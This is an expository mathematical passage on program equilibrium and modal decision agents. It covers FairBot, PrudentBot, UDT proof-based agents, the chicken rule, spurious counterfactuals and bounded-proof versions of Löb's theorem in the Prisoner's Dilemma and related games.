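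The players' theories can even contradict each other. Let G be a FairBot that searches in PA + □⊥, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. Let H be a FairBot that searches in PA+1, which has the opposite axiom, ¬□⊥. Just as "PA+1 proves S" is equivalent to □(¬□⊥ → S), "PA + □⊥ proves S" is equivalent to □(□⊥ → S). Let A be G's move against H and B be H's move against G. Then

PA ⊢ A ↔ □(□⊥ → B),
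PA ⊢ B ↔ □(¬□⊥ → A).

1. PA ⊢ □B → A. If B is provable, so is □⊥ → B, which is a weaker claim.
2. PA ⊢ □A → B, for the same reason.
3. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by the same proof as for two FairBots that both search in PA, which needs only these two implications.

The proof of cooperation uses only PA, the theory that G and H share. H's added axiom is true if PA is sound, and G's is false, but this makes no difference to the match.

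### Exploiting a FairBot with a false axiom

G's false axiom does matter against other opponents. PA + □⊥ is consistent if PA is, but it is unsound because it proves the false sentence □⊥.

Let InconBot be the player □⊥, "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it defects against everyone. G's condition for cooperating with it is

PA ⊢ G(InconBot) ↔ □(□⊥ → □⊥).

The sentence inside the outer box is logically true, so G cooperates and gets 0, while InconBot gets 3. Yet G defects against DefectBot, which makes the same moves as InconBot. G would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved □⊥ → ⊥, which expresses PA's own consistency.

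G loses to InconBot, which may look designed to exploit it, but also to an agent designed for another purpose. This agent, W, is the weakened PrudentBot from earlier, which makes both its searches in PA. W cooperates with G exactly when □G(W) ∧ □¬G(DefectBot) holds.

1. PA ⊢ G(DefectBot) ↔ □⊥, since G's condition is □(□⊥ → ⊥), or □¬□⊥, and we saw in the match between FairBot and ConBot that this is equivalent to □⊥.
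2. PA ⊢ □¬G(DefectBot) ↔ □⊥, because line 1 turns the left-hand side into □¬□⊥ again.
3. PA ⊢ W(G) ↔ □⊥, because □⊥ also implies the first half of W's condition.
4. PA ⊢ G(W), since G's condition is now equivalent to □(□⊥ → □⊥).

W therefore defects and G cooperates. The table compares G with the usual FairBot, assuming that PA is sound. Each opponent makes the same move against both.

| Opponent | Opponent's move | FairBot's move and payoff | G's move and payoff |
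| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 |
| DefectBot | defects | defects, 1 | defects, 1 |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 |
| W, the weakened PrudentBot | defects | defects, 1 | cooperates, 0 |
| InconBot | defects | defects, 1 | cooperates, 0 |

In a tournament against only the first four opponents, nobody could tell G from FairBot.

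In the chain of worlds, □⊥ is true only at world 0, so □(□⊥ → p) depends only on whether p is true there. G therefore cooperates with every modal opponent that cooperates at world 0, whatever the opponent does later. Every boxed claim is true at world 0, so InconBot and W both cooperate there, but they defect at all later worlds and so exploit G. G's choice in effect depends on how its opponent would act if PA were inconsistent, while the payoffs depend on how the opponent acts in the standard model.

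A FairBot that searches for proofs in any other theory extending PA is likewise unexploitable if and only if that theory is sound. If PA is sound, replacing it with PA+1 is therefore safe, and FairBot then also cooperates with ConBot, which does cooperate. Replacing PA with PA + □⊥ makes FairBot cooperate with InconBot and W, which defect.

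## Can a formula weigh payoffs instead of judging one opponent?

FairBot's and PrudentBot's formulas contain no payoffs, so both agents would make the same moves if the reward for defecting against a cooperator rose from 3 to 300. Earlier work studied agents that receive a full description of their situation, including the payoffs, and try to prove which action has the highest payoff.

### An agent for Newcomb's problem

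Vladimir Slepnev described one of these agents, which he had worked out with Vladimir Nesov, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT (updateless decision theory) is an approach to problems in which the environment depends on what an agent's algorithm decides, not only on what the agent physically causes.

Newcomb's problem is the standard example. Box 1 contains 1,000. Box 2 contains 1,000,000 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only box 2, and is empty otherwise. The agent can take only box 2 (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). Slepnev wrote the problem as a program U that runs the agent's program A twice, once to fill the boxes and once to make the choice, and then returns the agent's winnings.

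A can read the source code of both programs. It also has an oracle that determines whether a theory S, such as PA, proves a given sentence. It proceeds as follows:

1. If S proves that A does not take some action, A takes that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, A looks for a payoff u such that S proves "if A takes this action, U returns u". If it finds none for some action, it gives up.
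3. A takes the action with the highest payoff found.

Two lemmas show that A takes only box 2. The first is that S proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000. This follows from U's code alone. Both runs of A give the same answer, so if A returns 1, the predictor has filled box 2, and if A returns 2, box 2 is empty.

The second lemma is that if S is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S proved A = 1 → U = 42. By the first lemma, A = 1 would then imply that U returned both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove A ≠ 1. Step 1 would then make A do something S had proved it would not do, so S would have proved a falsehood. Slepnev first wrote that this would make S inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that it would only make S unsound.

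Slepnev called the first step "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov had stated the rule some months earlier as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". If S is sound, the agent never uses the rule. It is there so that S cannot prove in advance which actions the agent will reject.

### Spurious proofs

The rule is necessary because an implication with a false premise is true. If PA proves that an agent does not take some action, then for every outcome, good or bad, it also proves that taking the action leads to that outcome. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) calls such statements spurious counterfactuals and shows how they can mislead an agent that lacks the rule.

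Suppose one action pays 5 and another pays 10. The agent queries its oracle about possible payoffs one at a time and records the first provable one for each action. It starts with 5 for the action that pays 5, and with 0 for the action that pays 10. Let F be the sentence "the agent takes the action that pays 5".

1. PA proves that the first action pays 5, so the agent records 5 for it.
2. PA ⊢ □F → □(the agent does not take the second action), because it takes only one.
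3. PA ⊢ □F → □(if the agent takes the second action, it gets 0), because a false premise implies anything.
4. PA ⊢ □F → F, because an agent that has recorded 5 and 0 takes the first action.
5. PA ⊢ F, by Löb's theorem.

The agent therefore settles for a payoff of 5. PA has proved nothing false, since the claim that the second action gives a payoff of 0 is vacuously true of an agent that does not take it. The agent fails because PA can prove in what order the agent asks its questions, which step 4 requires.

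Slepnev gave a different example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The agent acts on any valid proof that some action is best, and a separate program supplies the proof. Let X be the statement that the agent gets 5 if it takes action 1 and at most 5 if it does not. In fact, the alternative yields 10. The program searches for a proof of X and gives the agent any proof it finds. The agent then takes action 1, which makes X true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Slepnev warned that an ordinary proof search could find such a proof by accident. If calculating the better action's payoff takes many steps, the spurious proof can be shorter because it skips that calculation.

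Benson-Tilsen worked out what his agent does for every order in which it can check the possible payoffs. For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first one it checks. It can record a false payoff only if PA proves that it does not take the action, and every payoff for that action is then provable. The agent avoids this problem if it first checks a payoff at least as high as any possible one. If PA proved that the agent did not take some action, the agent would record this maximum and take an action that PA had proved it did not take, so PA would be unsound. This is another form of the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen proved that no other order guarantees the best result in every problem of this kind. He still found the rule unsatisfying, because the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code.

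### Nisan's decision formula

Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, replaced the programs and the oracle with formulas of PA. A world function U gives a pair of payoffs. The agent A has two inputs, the Gödel number of U and an index, 0 or 1, that specifies which payoff in the pair is its own. Its output is C or D. The diagonal lemma allows A's definition to mention A's own output. For a given U and index, A is

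- D, if PA proves A = C;
- otherwise C, if PA proves A = D;
- otherwise C, if there are numbers a > b such that PA proves that the agent gets a if A = C and b if A = D;
- otherwise D.

The first two lines are the chicken rule. Nisan proved a lemma in four parts about their effects, which hold for any U.

| Part | Theorem of PA | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | □(A = C) → □⊥ | If PA proves A = C, the first line gives A = D. PA can prove this too, and so contradicts itself. |
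| 2 | □⊥ → A = D | An inconsistent PA proves everything, including A = C, so the first line applies. |
| 3 | □(A = D) → □□⊥ | If PA proves A = D, the second line gives A = C unless the first applies, which requires □⊥. PA can prove this too, and so proves □⊥. |
| 4 | (¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥) → A = C | By part 2, □□⊥ implies □(A = D). By part 1, ¬□⊥ rules out the first line, so the second applies. |

The sentence □□⊥ states that PA+1 is inconsistent. If PA+1 is consistent, then by parts 1 and 3 PA proves neither A = C nor A = D, and the agent never plays chicken. Nisan's results all assume that PA+1 is consistent, which is slightly stronger than assuming that PA is consistent.

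The simplest world function gives a payoff of a for C and b for D. If PA+1 is consistent, the agent chooses C exactly when a > b. When a > b, both payoffs can be proved in PA from the definition of U, so the third line applies. When a ≤ b, the third line would apply only if there were a proof of a wrong payoff for one of the actions. Combined with the right payoff, this would yield a proof that the agent does not take that action, and the lemma rules out such a proof. The agent therefore defaults to D.

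Now let two copies of the agent, A₀ and A₁, play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If PA+1 is consistent, both cooperate. (Nisan's payoffs are those used here minus 1, which makes no difference.)

1. Suppose PA+1 is consistent and A₀ = C. Then the third line applied. A cooperator gets 2 or 0 and a defector 3 or 1, so cooperation can pay more only if it pays 2 and defection pays 1. PA has therefore proved that A₁ makes the same move as A₀.
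2. It follows that PA proves the same two payoffs for A₁, so A₁ = C. The argument also works in the other direction. PA+2, which has the consistency of PA+1 as an axiom, therefore proves A₀ = A₁.
3. PA proves A₀ = A₁ without that axiom. If □⊥ holds, both defect by part 2. If ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥ holds, both cooperate by part 4. In the remaining case, PA+1 is consistent, and step 2 applies.
4. PA therefore proves that each copy gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and the third line makes both cooperate.

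Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem. Slepnev objected that the symmetric game should not need it, and Nisan later found the proof above. Here, unlike in the proof for two FairBots, PA proves that the two moves are equal without proving what they are.

### Trying each action once

In the chain of worlds, □⊥ holds only at world 0, and ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥ only at world 1. By parts 2 and 4, Nisan's agent therefore chooses D at world 0 and C at world 1 in every game. From world 2 onwards, it chooses C only if each action has had a constant payoff at all lower worlds and C's was higher. In effect, it tries each action once and then compares the results. The table gives the agent's move and payoff at each world.

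| Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 onwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| its copy | defects, 1 | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 | cooperates, 2 |
| CooperateBot | defects, 3 | cooperates, 2 | defects, 3 | defects, 3 |
| DefectBot | defects, 1 | cooperates, 0 | defects, 1 | defects, 1 |
| FairBot | defects, 3 | cooperates, 0 | defects, 1 | defects, 1 |

Like PrudentBot, the agent exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with its copy, but it does so without checking how its opponent plays against DefectBot. However, it doesn't get FairBot to cooperate. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and by part 1 of the lemma, PA never proves this about Nisan's agent unless PA is inconsistent. This follows from the rule that protects the agent from spurious proofs, and it affects any opponent that looks for a proof of cooperation.

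### Ranking the outcomes

Slepnev later removed both the oracle and the explicit chicken rule. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, the agent's action A and the outcome O are both sentences, and the simplest agent satisfies

A ↔ □(A → O).

The agent acts if PA proves that acting leads to the outcome it wants. In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev illustrates this with an offer of chocolate, where A means that the agent says yes and O means that it gets chocolate. If saying yes brings chocolate, O is equivalent to A, so the condition is □(A → A) and the agent says yes. If saying no brings chocolate, O is equivalent to ¬A, so the condition becomes □¬A, whose fixed point is □⊥. This is false if PA is consistent, so the agent says no and again gets chocolate.

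With more than two outcomes, the agent works down a ranked list. In Newcomb's problem, let A mean that it takes only box 2. Best of all would be the contents of both boxes, then box 2 alone, then box 1 alone. For each outcome, the agent asks first whether PA proves that taking one box leads to it, and then whether PA proves that taking two does. Neither action can actually bring the contents of both boxes. A proof that taking one box brings them is therefore a proof of ¬A, and a proof that taking two brings them is a proof of A. The next question, whether taking one box brings the million alone, has the answer yes. The whole list therefore reduces to

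A ↔ □¬A ∨ ¬□A.

The chicken rule appears again without being added, because the agent takes one box if PA proves that it won't, and two if PA proves that it will take one. A is true at world 0, false at world 1 and true from world 2 onwards, so the agent gets the million, and PA+2 is the first theory in the tower that proves this.

The list also makes spurious proofs less dangerous. The 2011 agent looked for one payoff per action, whereas this one considers every provable implication and acts on the one with the best outcome. Taking that action yields that outcome if PA is sound, and no other action provably leads to a better one. Spurious implications may remain, but a commenter on the post noted that they can arise only when the agent is already getting the best possible outcome.

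This guarantee covers only what PA can prove about each action, which is not always what we would want the agent to consider. Suppose that one action yields 5, and that another yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it yields 0. If PA is sound, the second action would yield 10. But if the agent checks the second action first, it takes that action only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent, so every boxed claim holds and the payoff is 0. PA therefore proves that taking the second action yields 0, and the agent takes the first action and gets 5.

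### More than two actions

One sentence can express a choice between two actions, and several together can express a choice among more options. In Slepnev's example, a driver must go straight at the first of two identical intersections and turn at the second to get home, but cannot remember which intersection comes next. The driver sees a coin flip at each one. One sentence is true if the driver goes straight after heads, and another is true if the driver goes straight after tails. Each can be true or false, so there are four policies. The two policies that ignore the coin never get the driver home, and each of the other two works for one of the four possible pairs of flips.

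*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* handles any number of actions by giving an agent one fully modalized formula for each. GL must prove that exactly one of these formulas holds, since otherwise the agent might take two actions at once, or none. A ranked list of conditions meets this requirement automatically. If G and H are the conditions for the first two of three actions, the formulas are G, ¬G ∧ H and ¬G ∧ ¬H. The agent also has to know which player it is, since different players can have different actions.

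The number of formulas grows quickly. In one of the post's games, three pirates each propose a division of ten gold coins. If two proposals match, the pirates adopt that division, and otherwise they throw the coins overboard. There are 66 possible divisions, so each agent needs 66 formulas. The game has no strong equilibrium, because two pirates could always gain by agreeing to take the third one's share.

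Even in a game with two actions, mutual cooperation can be a poor result if the payoffs change. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator pays 10 instead of 3. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium with 2 each, but players who took turns exploiting each other would average 5. The post achieves that average in a single round with four modal agents. One player chooses at random between X₁ and X₂, and the other between Y₁ and Y₂. X₁ exploits Y₁ and X₂ exploits Y₂, while Y₁ exploits X₂ and Y₂ exploits X₁, so each player has an even chance of getting the 10. Y₁ and Y₂ respond only to what their opponent does at world 0, where X₁ cooperates and X₂ defects, so the first player's random choice reaches the other through a move that does not affect the payoffs. This arrangement is not an equilibrium, because DefectBot exploits both X₁ and X₂. However, an infinite family of more complicated agents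 achieves the same average in equilibrium.

Agents can also randomise their moves. The post defines agents that choose between finitely many sets of probabilities according to what they can prove about their opponents' probabilities. This restores an equilibrium to matching pennies and ensures one in every other finite game whose payoffs are algebraic numbers. The post leaves open whether there is always an equilibrium that no other choice of agents would improve for everyone.

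### The game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If we count swerving as cooperation, we can use the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the two lowest exchanged. If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the one who goes straight gets 3 and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 2, and if they crash, each gets 0.

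*Modal Chicken* defines SwerveBot, which always swerves, NerveBot, which never does, and CarefulBot, which is meant to swerve exactly when its opponent does not. As we saw, a rule of this kind needs a box to avoid the liar paradox in self-play. There are two obvious ways to add one:

- The player swerves only if PA proves that the opponent goes straight. In self-play this gives S ↔ □¬S, which is false if PA is consistent, so the two copies crash.
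- The player swerves unless PA proves that the opponent swerves. This is the player N from earlier, and two copies of it both swerve.

The second version goes straight against SwerveBot and swerves against NerveBot and itself, as the post says CarefulBot does. The post also proposes a cleverer AstuteBot, meant to make CarefulBot swerve, but its author was unsure of the results. A commenter on *Modal Chicken* objected that one of the theorems would make the provability predicate unsound.

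CarefulBot avoids crashing into NerveBot but gets only 1, while NerveBot gets 3. A player facing CarefulBot therefore does best by submitting NerveBot. NerveBot cannot get 3 from FairBot, which in this game swerves only if PA proves that its opponent does. Two FairBots both swerve, and neither player can gain by switching to another bot. But FairBot crashes into NerveBot and gets 0, when it could have had 1 by swerving. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against DefectBot is both a punishment and the best reply, but in Chicken the punishment lowers the punisher's own payoff, which FairBot's formula does not take into account.

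Nisan's agent does take account of it. Against NerveBot, it crashes at world 0, swerves at world 1 for a payoff of 1, and keeps swerving after that. It goes straight against SwerveBot, and two copies of it both swerve. But because the agent always chooses the better reply to a fixed opponent, it gives NerveBot the same reward for never swerving as CarefulBot does.

### When the players differ

Nisan asked how his agent would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs for the two players. If only the sizes differ, his proof still works, because it depends on the order of each player's own payoffs, not on their sizes. But it also relies on the two copies trying the same action at the same world. If we swap the letters for A₁ alone, D means cooperation for A₁ and defection for A₀.

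| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 onwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A₀ | defects | cooperates | defects | defects |
| A₁ | cooperates | defects | defects | cooperates |
| Payoffs (A₀, A₁) | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

At worlds 0 and 1, each player seems to learn that the other does the opposite of what it does, so both defect at world 2. By world 3, defecting has given A₁ payoffs of both 3 and 1, so A₁ can't prove a single payoff for defecting. It falls back on D, which now means cooperation for A₁, and A₀ exploits it. Nisan proved that swapping the letters for both players does no harm, since the copies then make the same moves again.

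*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that the 2011 agent has to determine which of two payoffs is higher. This is straightforward for whole numbers and fractions, but no general procedure can compare arbitrary real numbers.

In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev called the case of identical players with identical payoffs trivial and the case of different algorithms moderately difficult. For different payoffs, he wrote, "we have no foothold at all". He added that the existing solutions for different algorithms, including cooperation by Löb's theorem, worked only because they favoured one outcome from the start. FairBot's formula, for example, singles out mutual cooperation as the outcome to look for.

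Bargaining offers no such obvious choice. Suppose two players must agree on how to divide some money, and each accepts its own proposed division exactly when PA proves that the other accepts it too. If both propose the same division, they agree by Löb's theorem, as two FairBots do. If one proposes 60 to 40 and the other 50 to 50, neither finds a proof and both get nothing, although each would have preferred either division. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies how far programs that read each other's code can reduce such failures. Slepnev listed bargaining and blackmail as further work, along with what an agent should want others to be able to prove about it.

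## Do the results hold for programs that must halt?

FairBot and PrudentBot are formulas, so their proof searches never have to be completed, but a program has to stop and return a move. Barasz and colleagues wrote that "with the right parameters all of our theorems will hold" for programs with limited searches, but they did not work out these parameters. Eight years later, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* still listed a PrudentBot with limited searches as an open problem, and called it unclear whether every modal agent has a limited version.

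The limited version of FairBot searches the texts of at most k symbols for its proof. There are finitely many such texts, so the program always halts. Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". CupodBot, introduced earlier, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

### What a limit changes

When k is very small, these programs find no proofs about their opponents. A CupodBot with a limit of 10 symbols cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion symbols, about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

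DupocBot is unexploitable at every k if its proof system is sound, for the same reason as FairBot. It also defects against DefectBot at every k, since a sound system cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates. Results in which DupocBot cooperates depend on k, because the proof it needs has to fit within k.

As a result, each DupocBot cooperates with only finitely many opponents, which has no parallel among the formulas. A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and a sentence about an opponent has to identify that opponent. There are only finitely many sentences of at most k symbols, so they can identify only finitely many opponents. Infinitely many programs always cooperate, for example CooperateBot with any amount of useless text added, and DupocBot defects against all but finitely many of them. So DupocBot, unlike every modal agent, does not treat equivalent opponents alike.

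*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) avoids this by letting the limit grow with the length of the opponent's text. Critch's FairBot searches for a proof of up to k + G(ℓ) symbols that the opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's text and G is an increasing function. He proves that if G grows fast enough, any two programs that cooperate whenever such a proof exists will cooperate with each other, even if they are written differently and have different values of k, provided both values are above some threshold. How fast G must grow depends on how much work it takes to check proofs inside the system. If this work is proportional to the length of the proof, as Critch expects for practical systems, his condition allows G(ℓ) = 7ℓ².

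### Löb's theorem for limited proofs

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, but the theorem's proof does not work with a fixed limit on proof length. Let □ₖA mean that A has a proof of at most k symbols. The derivability conditions then become statements about proof length, in which c is a constant and E(n) is the number of symbols the system needs to verify a proof of n symbols.

| | Without a limit | With a limit |
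| --- | --- | --- |
| D1 | If A is provable, so is □A. | If A has a proof of n symbols, □ₙA has a proof of at most E(n) symbols. |
| D2 | □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | □ₐ(A → B) → (□ᵦA → □ₐ₊ᵦ₊꜀B) |
| D3 | □A → □□A | □ₙA → □ₘ□ₙA, where m = E(n) |

Löb's proof uses a sentence L, equivalent to □L → S, and shows that if L is provable, so is S. Each step makes the proof longer, so if every box has the same limit k, a proof of L with k symbols would only give a proof of S with more than k symbols, which DupocBot would not find.

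Critch solves this by giving L a much smaller limit than the player. He also proves the result for all large k at once, with a single proof in which k is a variable. His theorem concerns a formula p(k) and a computable function f(k) that grows faster than the cost of verifying proofs of about log k symbols. If the system proves

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

for all k above some number, it also proves p(k) for all k above some possibly larger number.

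The system must be able to express every computable function and to write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does. With the numerals we have used so far, a sentence about a program with limit k would contain k copies of S, making it too long to appear in any proof the program could find. Critch also allows proofs to introduce abbreviations.

For DupocBot we can take f(k) = k. Let g(k) be the smaller limit, for example (log k)².

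1. By a version of the diagonal lemma with a variable, there is a formula L(k) that the system proves equivalent to □_g(k) L(k) → p(k), for every k.
2. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. The system can verify this proof in E(g(k)) symbols. Combining the two proofs with line 1 gives a proof of p(k). If k is large, this proof has fewer than k symbols, because g(k) and E(g(k)) grow much more slowly than k.
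3. By assumption, □ₖp(k) → p(k). So if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, p(k) is true. By line 1, this is what L(k) expresses, so the system has proved L(k) for all large k.
4. That proof has some fixed number of symbols. Putting a particular k into it adds only about log k more, so for large k the total is below g(k). L(k) therefore has a proof within its own limit, and p(k) follows by line 3.

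Let p(k) be the sentence that DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for every k. By Critch's theorem, the two copies cooperate for all large k. The same argument with cooperation and defection swapped shows that CupodBot defects against its copy for all large k. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* reports that when around 100 computer science students and faculty were asked to predict DupocBot's move against itself, about 95% expected the proof search to fail.

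The theorem does not give the value of k at which cooperation begins. Duclaux and colleagues proved that in their system E(n) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. With g(k) = (log k)², line 2 then requires (log k)³² to be less than k, even if we ignore all constants. With base-2 logarithms, this holds for large k only above 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. Cooperation may well begin at a much smaller k, especially if verifying a proof takes as little computation as Critch expects.

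Checking every text in alphabetical order would also take far too long, but the argument does not depend on the order of the search. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* points out that if both programs check the proof of mutual cooperation first, they will finish in a fraction of a second.

The limited theorem also corrects a mistake in that paper, about a program called DIMCID. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection, and cooperates otherwise. The paper gives mutual cooperation between DIMCID and CooperateBot as an easy example, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every opponent once k is large enough. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. An implication with a false premise is true, so a few more symbols extend this to a proof that if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects. DIMCID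 finds the longer proof and defects. DIMCID therefore defects if there is a short proof that it does, and by the limited version of Löb's theorem, it defects for all large k. Implications with false premises also misled the agents that looked for proofs about payoffs.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

The unlimited CupodBot cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot defects against it because PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable. This argument doesn't apply to limited searches, since a finite check can prove that such a search finds no proof. DupocBot might therefore prove that CupodBot's search finds no proof, and cooperate.

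*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* conjectured that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate, but could not prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, but this does not guarantee that they make opposite moves, because exchanging the actions in the programs' texts does not exchange them in the proof system. For instance, if the system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, a proof about one action may be longer than the corresponding proof about the other, and only one of them may fit within k.

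Duclaux and colleagues designed a proof system, which they call S, to remove this difference. Its language is that of arithmetic, with symbols for 0, 1, addition, multiplication and "less than", plus two constants, c_C for cooperation and c_D for defection. Its axioms are those of PA and one more:

(c_C = 0 ∧ c_D = 1) ∨ (c_C = 1 ∧ c_D = 0).

This means that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without settling which is which. S also has the version of this axiom with the two constants exchanged. A proof in S is a tree of steps, and its length is the number of symbols in it, counting every formula at every step. Each symbol counts as one, whichever symbol it is. Only finitely many proofs have at most k symbols, so their codes all lie below some number B(k), and S can express □ₖA by the formula

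∃d < B(k) (d codes a proof of A, and this proof has at most k symbols).

If we exchange c_C and c_D throughout any proof in S, we get a proof of the exchanged sentence with the same length. The logical steps remain valid because they do not depend on which constant appears. The axioms of PA contain neither constant, and the added axiom turns into its other version.

This is not enough by itself, because sentences about programs also contain codes. Suppose we write "DupocBot cooperates with CupodBot" with an ordinary numeral for each program. Exchanging the constants changes "cooperates" to "defects" but leaves the numerals unchanged, giving "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". We need the mirror image, "CupodBot defects against DupocBot".

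Duclaux and colleagues therefore give programs names that contain the constants. Inside a program's code, 0 stands for cooperation and 1 for defection. The function reval(u, w, x) takes the program with code x and replaces every action 0 with u and every action 1 with w, including those in the sentences for which the program searches. Suppose that DupocBot has a smaller code than CupodBot, and call this code r. The names are then

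DupocBot: reval(c_C, c_D, r)
CupodBot: reval(c_D, c_C, r).

In the intended reading, c_C is 0 and c_D is 1. The first name then leaves r unchanged and gives DupocBot's code, while the second swaps the actions and gives CupodBot's code. Swapping c_C and c_D turns each name into the other. If CupodBot has the smaller code, the same method works with the two programs' roles reversed. A program that is its own mirror image gets a name that doesn't use the constants.

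With these names, exchanging the constants in a sentence about a match gives the corresponding sentence about the mirror-image match. If a program finds a proof within k, its mirror image finds the exchanged proof within k. By following the programs step by step, one can show that replacing both players with their mirror images reverses both moves.

Replacing DupocBot and CupodBot with their mirror images swaps the two bots, so the match stays the same. But the replacement also reverses both moves, so the bots must make opposite moves. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it cannot cooperate while CupodBot defects. It therefore defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

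This result holds for every k because the argument uses only soundness and the symmetry of S, and doesn't require any particular proof to fit within the bound. The argument does not apply to a proof system that treats the two actions differently.

### Proving that a search has failed

A proof in S that a search with limit k has failed may need more than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program we can call AntiBot. When AntiBot plays against a copy of itself, it searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

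1. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate, and S would have proved a false sentence. S is sound, so there is no such proof.
2. AntiBot's search therefore fails, and it defects.
3. The sentence "AntiBot defects" is true, and S can prove it by a finite check, but every proof has more than k symbols.

Any proof that AntiBot's search fails needs only a few more lines to become a proof that AntiBot defects, so it too must be longer than k, or nearly that long.

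This matters whenever one program's move depends on the failure of another's search. DBot, for example, runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does there. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To cooperate too, DupocBot has to find a proof of at most k symbols that DBot cooperates with it, which requires proving that its own search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails.

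Let Con(n) be the sentence that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Proving that DupocBot defects against DefectBot amounts to proving Con(n) for an n slightly below k. A contradiction implies everything, so if it had a proof somewhat shorter than k symbols, "DefectBot cooperates" would have a proof of at most k symbols, and DupocBot would cooperate.

S can prove Con(n) for a particular n despite Gödel's second theorem, because this requires only a finite check. The question is how long the proof must be. Duclaux and colleagues cite a result by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that it must have at least n^ε symbols, for some positive ε. This does not rule out a proof of about n symbols, and Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether one exists, a question they call the bounded consistency problem.

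### PrudentBot with one limit or two

The original PrudentBot searches in PA for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and in the stronger PA+1 for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues study a limited PrudentBot that uses S and the same k for both searches. To cooperate with its copy, it must find a proof of at most k symbols that the copy defects against DefectBot. It can do so only if S can prove, in about k symbols, that no S-proof of up to nearly k symbols reaches a contradiction. The same condition applies when it plays DupocBot. If S has no proof that short, both players defect in both matches.

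They remark that with limits there is no stronger system to move to, "only a larger budget". They do not pursue this, but we can show that a larger limit for the second search is enough. Let K be a fast-growing computable function, and let P be a program that first searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. If there is none, P defects immediately. Otherwise it searches for a proof of at most K(k) symbols that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates if it finds one. P's text contains k and the rule for calculating K(k) rather than K(k) itself, because a sentence with K(k) written out might be too long for the first search.

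1. S proves that, for all large k, the sentence "P defects against DefectBot" has a proof of at most K(k) symbols. There are two cases.
   - If the sentence is true, P's first search fails, and S can verify this by checking all texts of at most k symbols. We choose K so that the whole check fits. Since P stops after the first search, the check does not include the longer one.
   - If the sentence is false, the first search has found a proof that DefectBot cooperates. S also has a short proof that DefectBot defects. Together they give a contradiction, from which every sentence follows, including the one we want. This proof is only slightly longer than k.
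2. So when P plays its copy, S proves that the second search succeeds for all large k. P then cooperates if the first search succeeds. If p(k) is the sentence that P cooperates with its copy, S proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all large k.
3. By the limited version of Löb's theorem, P cooperates with its copy for all large k.

The second case never occurs, because S is sound. But S cannot prove in general that it never occurs, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. The argument works because S can prove that the test succeeds in either case.

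Almost the same argument shows that P and DupocBot cooperate for large k. P's second search uses the same kind of proof about DupocBot. If mutual cooperation has a proof of at most k/2 symbols, both players can then find the proofs they need, so Critch's theorem applies with f(k) = k/2. P is also unexploitable. It defects against CooperateBot because S does not prove the false sentence that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot.

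The table compares P with the one-limit version for large k. DupocBot has the limit k.

| Version of PrudentBot | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against DupocBot | against its copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One limit, if the consistency proofs fit | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| One limit, if they do not fit | defects | defects | defects | defects |
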